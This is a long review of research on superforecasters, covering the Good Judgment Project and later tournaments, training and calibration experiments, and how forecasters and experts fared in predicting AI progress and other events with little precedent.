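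The selection still found real skill. On these figures, the group would have outperformed about 94% of the field without the teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The improvement after the invitation cannot be credited to teamwork alone, since some of the people who narrowly missed out had worked without training. But teamwork probably contributed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions.

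The team explanation does not account for the two-year results for ordinary forecasters, because Mellers and colleagues left the elite teams out of their analysis. Including those teams did not change the results.

### Effort and frequent updating

The best forecasters may have just worked harder. In the two-year study, the number of forecasts a person made per question had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.49. Time spent on a question before forecasting came next among personal measures, at 0.30, while scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated at 0.23. A tournament that averages daily scores rewards people for following the news closely. Someone who checks it every morning can fail to foresee a government's collapse, move to 95% as soon as it happens, and still gain on everyone who looks a week later.

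To test whether accuracy came entirely from following the news, Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question. As expected, updating no longer mattered, but intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork still predicted accuracy about as well as before. Following the news therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The test links first forecasts to people's traits and working conditions, but it does not directly show that someone whose first forecasts are good one year will make good first forecasts the next.

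Forecasters can also overreact to news, so updating well takes more than diligence. Atanasov (2021) describes an analysis of more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions over the tournament's four years. The analysis separately measured how often forecasters changed their minds, how far they moved, and how often they restated their previous forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, cite a separate study by Augenblick and Rabin, which found that most of the project's forecasters moved more in total than their starting points justified. Skill at updating may therefore include knowing when to leave a forecast unchanged.

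### Choice of questions

Participants could skip questions, so someone might have earned a good average by answering only easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardized scores within each question, dividing the difference between a person's score and the question's average by the standard deviation. A forecaster then gains nothing from an easy question that everyone gets right. The number of questions people attempted was also almost unrelated to their accuracy.

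Standardization does not remove every advantage of choosing which questions to answer. Someone who knows a lot about Greece and answers only questions about Greece will still beat the average on them. The rules encouraged this. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of their condition, so it made sense to answer only when they expected to do better. Participants attempted 61% of the questions on average, so narrow specialists cannot account for most of the results, but some of the measured skill may be skill at choosing which questions to skip.

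Questions also usually become easier as the deadline approaches, so a person who joins late has an advantage over one who forecast from the first day. Correcting for this requires a model of how difficulty changes over time.

### Questions that end in no change

Many tournament questions ask whether something dramatic will happen within a few months, and often it does not. If the event happens in a fifth of the yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gives the base rate of 20% scores 0.32 on the two-answer scale, close to the participants' average of 0.30. When most other people exaggerate the chance of dramatic events, this forecaster will also beat them repeatedly, and that persistent advantage would come from one good habit.

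Neither standardization nor a high alpha can rule out that forecasters did well by habitually predicting no change, because that habit helps on nearly every question and so looks consistent. The most relevant finding is that, with few exceptions, the same traits and behaviours predicted accuracy on close calls and on questions with clear-cut outcomes. That counts against the idea that the best forecasters only predicted no change, but it does not show how much of their advantage remains when change occurs. The best individual scores are harder to explain by this habit. Kokotajlo reports that Doug Lorch, the top superforecaster in the second year, scored 0.14. Quoting the base rate on yes-or-no questions would give that score only if about 8% of them ended in change. But Lorch was the best of a very large field and had probably also been lucky.

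A good sense of how rarely things change is a real skill that may be useful in many fields, but it would be a handicap in judging an event that matters only because it breaks with the past.

### A later tournament with random assignment

IARPA ran another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to find good ways of combining human judgment with statistical models. It randomly assigned volunteers to research groups, so no group could do well just because its reputation attracted better people. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied the forecasters in one of these groups. In the first season, from March to November 2018, 326 of them made at least five forecasts on 188 questions. Nearly half of the questions were about which of several ordered ranges a number, such as the price of gold on a given day, would fall into.

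The authors measured skill with an item response model, a method that test designers use because some questions reveal more about ability than others. An easy arithmetic problem separates weak students from average ones, but tells an examiner nothing about who is brilliant. The version for forecasting estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each person at the same time:

expected accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−ct) + λθ.

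Here t is the time left until the question resolves. In the model, an average forecaster's accuracy starts near b₀ when the outcome is far off and approaches b₁ as the outcome nears, at a speed set by c. The forecaster's skill is θ, which is 0 for an average person and 1 for someone one standard deviation better. λ measures how strongly a question separates good forecasters from bad ones.

Suppose that an average forecaster puts 50% on the right answer to a question at some point. A forecaster with a skill of 1 would put about 69% on it if the question's λ is 0.5, and about 98% if λ is 2. The model therefore gives more weight to results on questions with the higher λ. It also gives less credit for being right a day before the deadline than two months before.

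To test whether skill lasted, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu compared scores on the first 94 questions to resolve with scores on the other 94. The correlation was 0.36 for the item response model, 0.36 for a simple average of standardized accuracy, and 0.40 for an intermediate method that adjusts for difficulty and time. These correlations are lower than the Good Judgment Project's 0.65, but participants answered an average of only 14 questions, or about seven in each half. The Good Judgment Project's consistency implies a reliability of only about 0.2 to 0.3 for seven questions, so skill seems to have been at least as stable here.

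In the same study, past performance predicted accuracy better than tests did by the time 20 questions had resolved. Volunteers had spent about 50 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before they started forecasting. Their skill was then re-estimated each time another ten questions resolved, up to 80, and the estimates were used to predict accuracy on the remaining 108. Test results and personal details such as education explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. After 80 questions, a model that added past performance explained 57% with item response scores and 34% with simple averages. On held-out questions, though, the intermediate method predicted accuracy about as well as the item response model.

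"Past performance" in this comparison included how active people had been. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better predictor than estimated skill, which supports the effort explanation. For the second season, in 2019, the organisers recruited 547 paid workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and required at least five forecasts in each weekly session, so activity varied much less. Estimated skill was then the best predictor as soon as it became available. Past scores and the other measures together explained 53% of the differences after 200 questions. Differences in effort matter, but skill persists even among people who do similar amounts of work.

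Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank the known signs of skill, with measures based on accuracy first and expertise, such as degrees and professional experience, last. But almost all of this evidence concerns geopolitics, and the 2021 study leaves open whether its results extend to other fields.

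### The claimed 30% margin over intelligence analysts

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat professionals who had access to classified information. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the project's top 1% were 30% more accurate than those professionals. David Ignatius of the Washington Post had given a similar figure in a November 2013 column.

The main data come from a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in which US analysts traded contracts on future events and the prices served as probabilities. On 139 questions between the autumn of 2013 and the summer of 2014, the project's best method had a Brier score 34.7% lower than the market's, at about 0.15 against 0.23. Fewer than a fifth of these questions had closed when the Ignatius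 column came out, so the column's figure must have rested on other or partial evidence.

The research consultancy Arb found in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) that the study does not support the popular claim. The project's 0.15 came from an algorithm that combined the forecasts of a large pool of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and high test scores, then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' figure came from a market that seems to have had little trading.

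When both sides used a market, the project's forecasters and the analysts did about equally well. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts' market. Most of the 34.7% margin therefore seems to come from a better way of combining forecasts. Goldstein's team also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a margin. But they replied that several other methods came within 2% of that algorithm.

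Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, sells forecasts and so has a commercial interest in its figures. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* notes that "Superforecaster" is now a trademark. Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, repeat the 34.7% but concede that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The concession is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest. They also argue indirectly from the following year's results, when a market of superforecasters was not significantly more or less accurate than the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. But the analysts were not part of that comparison, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two methods were equally accurate.

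It is also unclear how well the market's traders represent analysts. In a comment on Arb's review, a co-author of a white paper on forecasting for the US government points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. If so, the market's results would understate what analysts can do in their own fields. But the traders were a small group of volunteers, as Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019). Analysts who enjoy forecasting, and are good at it, were probably more likely to join.

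According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), policymakers mostly read written reports, in which agencies made negligible use of the prediction market. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner compared the market with 41 such reports. The reports described likelihood in words, which readers had to translate into probabilities. These readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them.

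Arb's review found only one study, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

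## Experiments on teaching forecasting skill and carrying it to other tasks

The records of the Good Judgment Project show that some people stay better at forecasting than others, but not whether the skill can be taught or is useful outside world politics. To test whether it can be taught, the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive either a short lesson or no lesson.

### An hour of training

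*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four seasons of IARPA's tournament. Volunteers took tests of reasoning and thinking style and were then randomly assigned to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour. It explained how to start from a base rate, how far to adjust for new evidence, why it helps to average independent estimates, when to use a statistical model, and which mistakes people commonly make with probabilities. Both groups then forecast for about nine months. The table gives their average scores on the two-answer Brier scale.

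| Season | Untrained | Trained | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability lesson | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario lesson | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the best season. All the differences are statistically significant, and they are large for one hour of training. In standardized scores, the gains run from 0.07 to 0.15, between a quarter and a little over half of the gain from an invitation to an elite team.

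Returning volunteers kept their condition, so the four seasons are not separate trials. In the second season, 301 of the 399 people analysed were returning volunteers. Among newcomers, training improved scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth seasons. None of these results is statistically significant by itself, but chance alone would produce three results this strong less than 1% of the time.

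The analysis is weaker because it covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a season. In the first season 152 untrained volunteers did so, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the groups started at equal size, more of the trained people dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more motivated than the untrained volunteers who stayed.

It is unclear why the first season's scenario lesson worked as well as its lesson on probability. The scenario lesson taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already train their analysts. Both lessons may have reduced the same error, such as overconfidence. Or any lesson might have helped by making people take the task more seriously. This remains possible because the untrained group received no substitute lesson. Trained forecasters probably did not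 do better because they spent more time forecasting, at least in the fourth season, when they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on it and untrained forecasters reported 4.1.

### What practice added

Judging many one-off events over a year in the tournament apparently did not make people better at it. In the second season, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39. In the third, the untrained veterans did worse, averaging 0.36 against the newcomers' 0.33. Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from previous experience in any season.

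This comparison is weaker than the one for training, because nobody assigned experience at random. The third season's newcomers included people from rival teams in IARPA's programme, who had presumably forecast before. The project had also moved its top 2% of forecasters out of the veterans' groups, although losing them would worsen a group's average by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Forecasters' scores improved over each season, but this may not reflect learning, because questions become easier as their deadlines approach.

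As in the two-year study, people who made more forecasts per question scored better, and they did so in every season. The paper calls this "targeted practice", but frequent updating improves scores even when the forecaster learns nothing from it. Trained people updated more often, and in the first season this accounted for about a sixth of their advantage over untrained people. The same analysis found a significant effect in the third season but not in the second or fourth.

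So an hour of instruction improved forecasting more than a year of seeing outcomes did. Because of luck, a forecaster can hardly tell from a few dozen results which of her habits to change, but she can learn this directly from a lesson.

### Which lessons went with accuracy

From the third season, the training used the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters stand for general advice: use comparison classes, hunt for information, adjust forecasts, use mathematical models, hold post-mortems and select the right questions. The other four concern politics: know the powerful players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and the wildcards. In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in a forecast, and they submitted 6,714 explanations.

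Forecasts that cited comparison classes (also called reference classes) had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for those that cited mathematical models, 0.37 for those with no box ticked, and 0.49 for those from the untrained group. When the researchers tested all ten principles together, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores. "Other perspectives" and post-mortems were associated with worse ones, though people usually hold a post-mortem because a forecast has failed. As a group, the general principles predicted accuracy, but the political ones did not.

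Chang and colleagues illustrate the method with the belief, held before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, about 13% had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and in the Middle East the figure was about 17%. These rates don't settle the matter, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, which puts it in a smaller class with a presumably higher rate. But an analyst who starts at 17% has to say what evidence justifies moving to near certainty, and Chang and colleagues found no record that anyone did.

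These results suggest that the most useful part of the training was also the most general, since nearly any event belongs to some reference class. But they are only correlations, and the questions for which forecasters can find a good reference class are probably easier. The third season's lesson also included advice to look for subjects where the forecaster had an advantage. Some of that season's gain, which was the smallest of the four, may therefore come from better choice of questions rather than better judgment.

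Training helped people of high and low cognitive ability about equally after the first season. But it prepared volunteers for tournament questions, and the researchers scored them on that same kind of question, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to other tasks.

### Superforecasters on other tests of judgment

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct test, reported in *How generalizable is good judgment?*. They gave two online surveys, six months apart, to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments, and University of Pennsylvania undergraduates who had never forecast. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 students, and the second had 67, 90 and 186. Some forecasters took both.

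Eight of the problems had right answers. In one, the respondent has intercepted a radio message ordering a missile strike and must work out whether the Red or the Blue team sent it. The message used a cipher called Alpha and a low frequency. The respondent may steal two of four records. Each record shows how often one team uses either each cipher or each frequency. The sensible choice is two records about the same feature, because knowing how often Red uses Alpha is little help without knowing how often Blue does. Someone picking at random would choose such a pair a third of the time.

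Two problems put the respondent in the place of a doctor. In the first, a patient has one of two diseases, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the doctor can order one of two tests. The first test is positive for 90% of patients with the more likely disease and 20% of patients with the less likely one. The second is positive for 90% of patients with the less likely disease and 10% of patients with the more likely one. The second test is slightly better, because it leads to the right treatment 90% of the time, against 88% for the first, but many people prefer the first, which will probably confirm the more likely disease. In the second problem, the doctor can order a scan whose result could never change the treatment, so the right answer is to skip it.

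The remaining five require Bayes' rule, which combines a base rate with new evidence. In the best known of these, 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. Of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and test positive, and about 950 test positive without having it, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of cancer. An answer counted as correct if it was within one percentage point.

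| Share who answered correctly | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing two useful records | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choosing the better medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Skipping the useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Two cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
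| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on every measure, but their lead was not always statistically significant. The three groups did not differ significantly on the intercepted message, though only the superforecasters beat chance. Superforecasters and regular forecasters also did not differ significantly on the useless scan. Superforecasters did significantly better than both other groups on the choice of medical test and on all five Bayesian problems.

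Superforecasters who got a Bayesian problem wrong were about as far off as the regular forecasters and students who got it wrong. On the breast cancer problem, their average error was 44 percentage points, against 52 for regular forecasters and 47 for students. Across the five problems, only one of ten such comparisons favoured the superforecasters. If they had a better general feel for evidence, their wrong answers should have been closer to the correct ones. It seems more likely that a larger share of them knew a particular rule.

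Participants in both surveys also gave the number they thought a phrase such as "likely" or "almost impossible" conveys in an intelligence report, with examples ranging from a Chinese seizure of a disputed shoal to an HIV vaccine. Superforecasters put the extreme phrases further apart and usually gave narrower ranges for what a phrase could mean, but they were no better at keeping a phrase's meaning constant from one event to another. This part of the study is weaker evidence about judgment than the rest, because there is no correct number for "likely".

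Mellers and colleagues then tested whether the abilities go together. Correlations between the kinds of task ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. Even these may overstate the evidence for a single skill, because the calculation pools all three groups, and any two tests on which superforecasters beat students will correlate in the pooled data. A combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. After correcting for unreliable measurement, which raised the figures to 0.73 and 0.84, Mellers and colleagues concluded that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought. But a correction that large implies that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5, which means the tests were only loosely related.

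### Selected groups and paper problems

The superforecasters in this study were already a selected group, from the top 2% of their seasons. On average, they were more intelligent than other forecasters, and about two-thirds had postgraduate degrees. Any of these differences could explain a better grasp of Bayes' rule, and nobody had tested them on these problems before they started forecasting. The students were on average 17 years younger than the forecasters and had no degrees.

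The superforecasters had worked in teams and taken lessons on base rates and updating beliefs, which the Bayesian problems test. The regular forecasters seem a fairer comparison group than the others, but they had worked alone and without training. Of those approached for the first survey, 69% of the superforecasters answered, compared with 48% of the regular forecasters. The study therefore shows that people chosen for accurate forecasts tend to do well on some other problems, but it cannot show that forecasting made them do well.

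To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a season of forecasting and then test them on a different task. The training trial used random assignment but scored only people's forecasts. The 2017 study did use other tasks, but it did not assign people at random.

All the tasks also involved only judgments made on paper or on a screen. Even in the missile problem, where respondents play a commander with fighter jets, they only click on two records and name a team. Nobody had to devise a plan, carry it out or deal with an opponent who reacted.

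### Calibration training on other tasks

Older experiments trained people on one task and tested them on others, but they dealt mostly with calibration, the easier half of forecasting skill. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the learning came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

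*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that the 12 participants in the longer course began with confidence 6.3 percentage points above their accuracy and ended with it 2.0 points above. The participants learned so quickly that the researchers suspect they had simply discovered how much to lower their stated confidence. The paper also reports that the benefit did not carry over to tasks with the same answer format but different subject matter.

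The same paper also reports an experiment in which 73 volunteers wrote down reasons for and against each possible answer before stating their confidence. Without any feedback, overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, roughly what the 11 sessions had achieved. A second experiment, which asked for only one or two reasons, found that reasons against the chosen answer helped and reasons for it did not, although the effects were much smaller. A person could look for contrary evidence on any question, unlike a habit of subtracting ten points from stated confidence, which would not suit every question. But these volunteers were following instructions, and the experiments do not show that they would do it unprompted elsewhere.

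Later work has mostly confirmed that feedback helps on the trained task. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal) found that feedback on calibration improved it over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Transfer to other tasks has remained patchy. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the true value. Before training, 42% of the trained group's ranges contained it. After feedback on general knowledge questions, this rose to 59% on new general knowledge questions and 50% on petroleum engineering questions, so about half of the gain seemed to carry over. But the untrained group did equally well on the engineering questions, which suggests no transfer. The study had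 too few participants to show which interpretation is right.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial calibration course of three to four hours. Both tests covered the populations of cities and used two formats. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure of, and they also judged statements true or false and said how confident they were. They were overconfident about the ranges at first and improved a great deal after the course, but they were underconfident about the true-or-false statements and became more so. Analysts who improved most on one format were no more likely to improve on the other.

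The course seems to have taught the analysts to be less confident, whether or not they needed to be. If Kelly and Mandel had tested only ranges, the course would have looked successful. Their study had no untrained group, so some of the change might have happened anyway, but practice alone would not obviously push people away from the right level of confidence on one format and towards it on the other. Two years after Lichtenstein's own training experiments, she and Kadane wrote that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

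Correcting for a bias helps only on tasks where the bias is the same. On an unfamiliar task, a forecaster may not know whether she is overconfident or underconfident, and without feedback she has no way to find out. The tournament lessons may transfer better because they included a method, looking for comparable cases, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Regular environments and clear feedback

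Psychologists have also studied judgment in real professions. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they set out to settle their disagreement and concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition that develops only under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between signs a person could notice and what happens next, a property they call high validity. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

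Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing an infection before the blood test comes back positive, though at first they cannot say how. Stock pickers fail the first condition because a share price already reflects any public sign of its future. Kahneman and Klein classify both stock picking and long-term political forecasting as zero-validity environments. They relied on Tetlock's earlier study, in which experts did no better than newspaper readers.

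IARPA's tournament began two years later and dealt mostly with events less than a year away. Some forecasters stayed ahead of the rest, which shows that this environment has some validity. The results do not contradict the conclusion about long-term forecasts, which the tournament hardly tested.

A tournament meets part of the second condition. Resolution rules and scores make the feedback unequivocal, which is more than most political analysts ever get. But the feedback was slow, because questions often stayed open for months, and there was little of it. Over two years, the average participant attempted fewer questions than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers answered in a single session. On this account, it is not surprising that experience without instruction helped so little.

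However, Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and tournament forecasters have weeks to look things up and calculate. They agree that when the available signs are only weakly predictive, simple statistical formulas tend to beat people, mainly because a formula applies the same weights every time. They cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate in about half, human judges were more accurate in eight, and the two did equally well in the rest. Starting from a base rate is a crude formula of this kind, which may be why it helped forecasters who had no chance to develop intuition.

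Expertise also tends to be narrower than the expert's job. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think that such "fractionated" expertise is the rule, and that experts are bad at sensing where theirs ends because a wrong intuition feels just like a right one. Klein is more hopeful about experts who meet an unfamiliar case in a familiar job, since good ones often notice that something does not fit. A doctor who notices this can stop and search for the true diagnosis. But firefighters inside a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding may have no time to search, and they will not have learned from earlier fires when the building will fall.

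## How skilled forecasters fare on events without close precedent

Forecasters, like those firefighters, can meet a case that their past experience does not cover. The word "unique" obscures this because it is used for two kinds of event. Some events happen only once but have plenty of past cases to compare them with, such as a particular leader losing office in a particular year. Others are new in kind, so no past case resembles them closely enough to supply a base rate.

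### Which tournament questions are new in kind

The table sorts six subjects from real tournament questions. IARPA asked about the first four, and the last two come from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity.

| Subject of the question | Where a forecaster could start | New in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Berlusconi leaving office before 2012 | How long Italian prime ministers last | No |
| Deaths in a South China Sea clash | Earlier clashes in the same waters | No |
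| The gap between German and Spanish bond yields | Past movements of the same gap | No |
| The fall of Assad's regime in 2013 | Other rulers facing civil wars | No |
| The cost of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024 | Earlier costs and their trend | No |
| The year AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | No earlier medals by AI | Largely |

For the first five, a forecaster could look up a frequency or a trend and then adjust it, as the Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to do. For the Olympiad question, the possible starting points led to different estimates. No AI had ever won a medal, which suggests a probability near zero, but programs had already beaten the best humans at chess and Go, which suggests that an AI would eventually win one.

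Newness is a matter of degree, because it depends on how the forecaster describes the event, which is the reference class problem again. The COVID-19 pandemic surprised most governments, but *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) places it near the familiar end of the scale, since microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic 20 years earlier.

They also explain that IARPA wanted events with a likelihood between 10% and 90% to avoid questions so hard that nobody could beat chance or so easy that everyone would be right. An event of a new kind often looks much less likely than 10% until shortly before it happens, so the rule would have excluded most such events. The four years of results therefore provide little evidence of how well forecasters predict them.

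### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament came closer to testing forecasters on new kinds of event. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions covered the next few years and the rest of the century, and participants had an incentive to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

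According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But 38 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference. By the arithmetic used earlier for two forecasters, 38 yes-or-no questions, even if independent, would reliably reveal a constant error only if it were about 30 percentage points or more.

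The two groups have similar averages but differ greatly on AI. The next table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
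| AI reaching gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

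On all these questions, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. That caution helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI, which may partly explain why the two groups performed equally well overall. If so, the superforecasters had a good general habit but no special ability to tell which technology was about to advance quickly.

Comparison with simple rules supports this reading. Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The participants still outperformed a sample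 of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on extinction and other long-term risks deserved more trust. They found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and forecasts of those risks. A real link would have been hard to detect, because so few questions had resolved and participants differed so little in accuracy. For now, however, a good score on the early questions gives little reason to prefer anyone's estimate for 2100.

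### Repeated misses on AI progress

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on MATH and other tests. He wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the forecasters had thought results as high as the first year's very unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated AI's progress.

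Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

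Experts also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

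The four AI outcomes that superforecasters judged unlikely in 2022 were not independent, because the same advances in training and computing power raised every score. An AI good enough to win Olympiad gold, for example, was almost bound to do well on MATH. Multiplying the four forecast probabilities as if the outcomes were independent puts the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. If the gold medal made the other three results certain, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, so the forecasts still missed badly, but by much less than the first figure implies.

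Todd's account of his own errors shows how one belief can spoil many forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which lowered several forecasts. He also did not appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

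The misses are therefore closer to one wrong judgment about the speed of AI progress than to dozens of separate failures. But superforecasters kept making that judgment from 2021 to 2026, even as results came in. They were not all the same people throughout, so the record doesn't show that particular individuals failed to learn. Still, if skill at one-off events included noticing when an old base rate had stopped working, one would expect at least the later groups to have done better.

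People who followed AI closely forecast some of its progress in 2025 well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in the field. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a benchmark of machine learning research, slightly too high on one of software engineering, and 20 points too low on one of cybersecurity. Their worst miss was on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion.

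Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, but those who expected it later were about equally accurate. This suggests that the group's accuracy came from knowledge of the field rather than from optimism that happened to fit the year. The questions were also easier than the Olympiad question had been in 2022, because the tests already had published scores and forecasters had to look only one year ahead. Revenue had a past trend as well, but many respondents seem to have assumed that it would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

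### Forecasts over decades

Over a longer time span, the world has more chances to depart from precedent. Few old long-range forecasts can be graded, partly because people worded them too vaguely, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has pointed out. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a set from Tetlock's files that can be graded. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

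The table shows average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1. The base-rate rows show what someone would have scored by giving every country the true rate of change for that period, which no one could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
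| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
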